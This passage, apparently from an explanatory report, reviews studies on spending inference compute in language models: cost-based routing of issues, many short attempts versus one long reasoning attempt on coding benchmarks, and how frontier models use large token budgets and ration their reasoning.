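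He and colleagues could predict the cost of failure better, so they ranked issues by predicted cost alone and assigned those at the top to a stronger, more expensive system. This raised success on the most costly issues from 19.4% with random assignment to 51.1%, while overall accuracy stayed about the same. An experiment that changed only the number of attempts by a single model showed the same advantage. The method improves results on costly queries by worsening them on less costly ones, so it is useful only if the cost estimates are sound. Only 44 of the 300 issues were in the most costly group.

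### Longer attempts and more attempts

A system can also use more compute on a hard query by letting the model reason for longer within one attempt. This can raise the pass rate, while extra attempts only add chances to succeed at the same rate. If eight short attempts use as much compute as one long one and each has a pass rate of 5%, at least one succeeds 34% of the time. The long attempt is better if its pass rate is above 34%. If short attempts never succeed, only changing the attempt can help.

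*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compares eight attempts without extended reasoning with one reasoning attempt on three programming benchmarks. On MBPP+, the two approaches were within 0.2 points of each other in accuracy, and the eight short attempts took less than half the time. On HumanEval+, the reasoning attempt was 1.3 points more accurate and faster. On LiveCodeBench, the short attempts were 1.3 points more accurate in about the same time.

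On LiveCodeBench, reasoning also narrowed the gap between coverage and the accuracy of the program chosen by the visible tests, from 12.5 points to 3.4. Longer reasoning can therefore reduce the losses from an imperfect verifier as well as produce more correct candidates.

For frontier models, the best evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, up to 30 million tokens per attempt. Newer models usually gained more from large budgets and solved harder tasks with them. A task that seems unsolvable after a short attempt may therefore be solvable in a longer one.

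McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with several shorter ones with the same total number of tokens. Splitting the budget worked best on question-answering benchmarks and worst on tasks in a persistent environment, such as a terminal. Newer models gained less from splitting. On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten attempts than with one. That test had only 12 problems, but the result suggests a strong model may do better on a hard problem with one long attempt than with many short ones.

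Models don't yet ration their own reasoning well. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) describes an exam in which a model must divide one token budget among questions that vary in difficulty and value. Both open and frontier models mostly worked through the questions in order and used too many tokens on the early ones. When asked to plan first, they spread their effort more evenly but still didn't favour the questions worth more. In a study of five reasoning models, He and colleagues found a similar problem. Some models used about as many tokens on issues with minor consequences as on issues with serious ones, and the others often reached their token limit.

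OpenAI and Anthropic let users set a model's reasoning effort, which affects how much the model reasons within an attempt. McFadyen and colleagues used "high" for OpenAI's models and "xhigh" for Anthropic's. None of these studies measured how commercial products choose the number of parallel attempts, or whether they give hard queries more.
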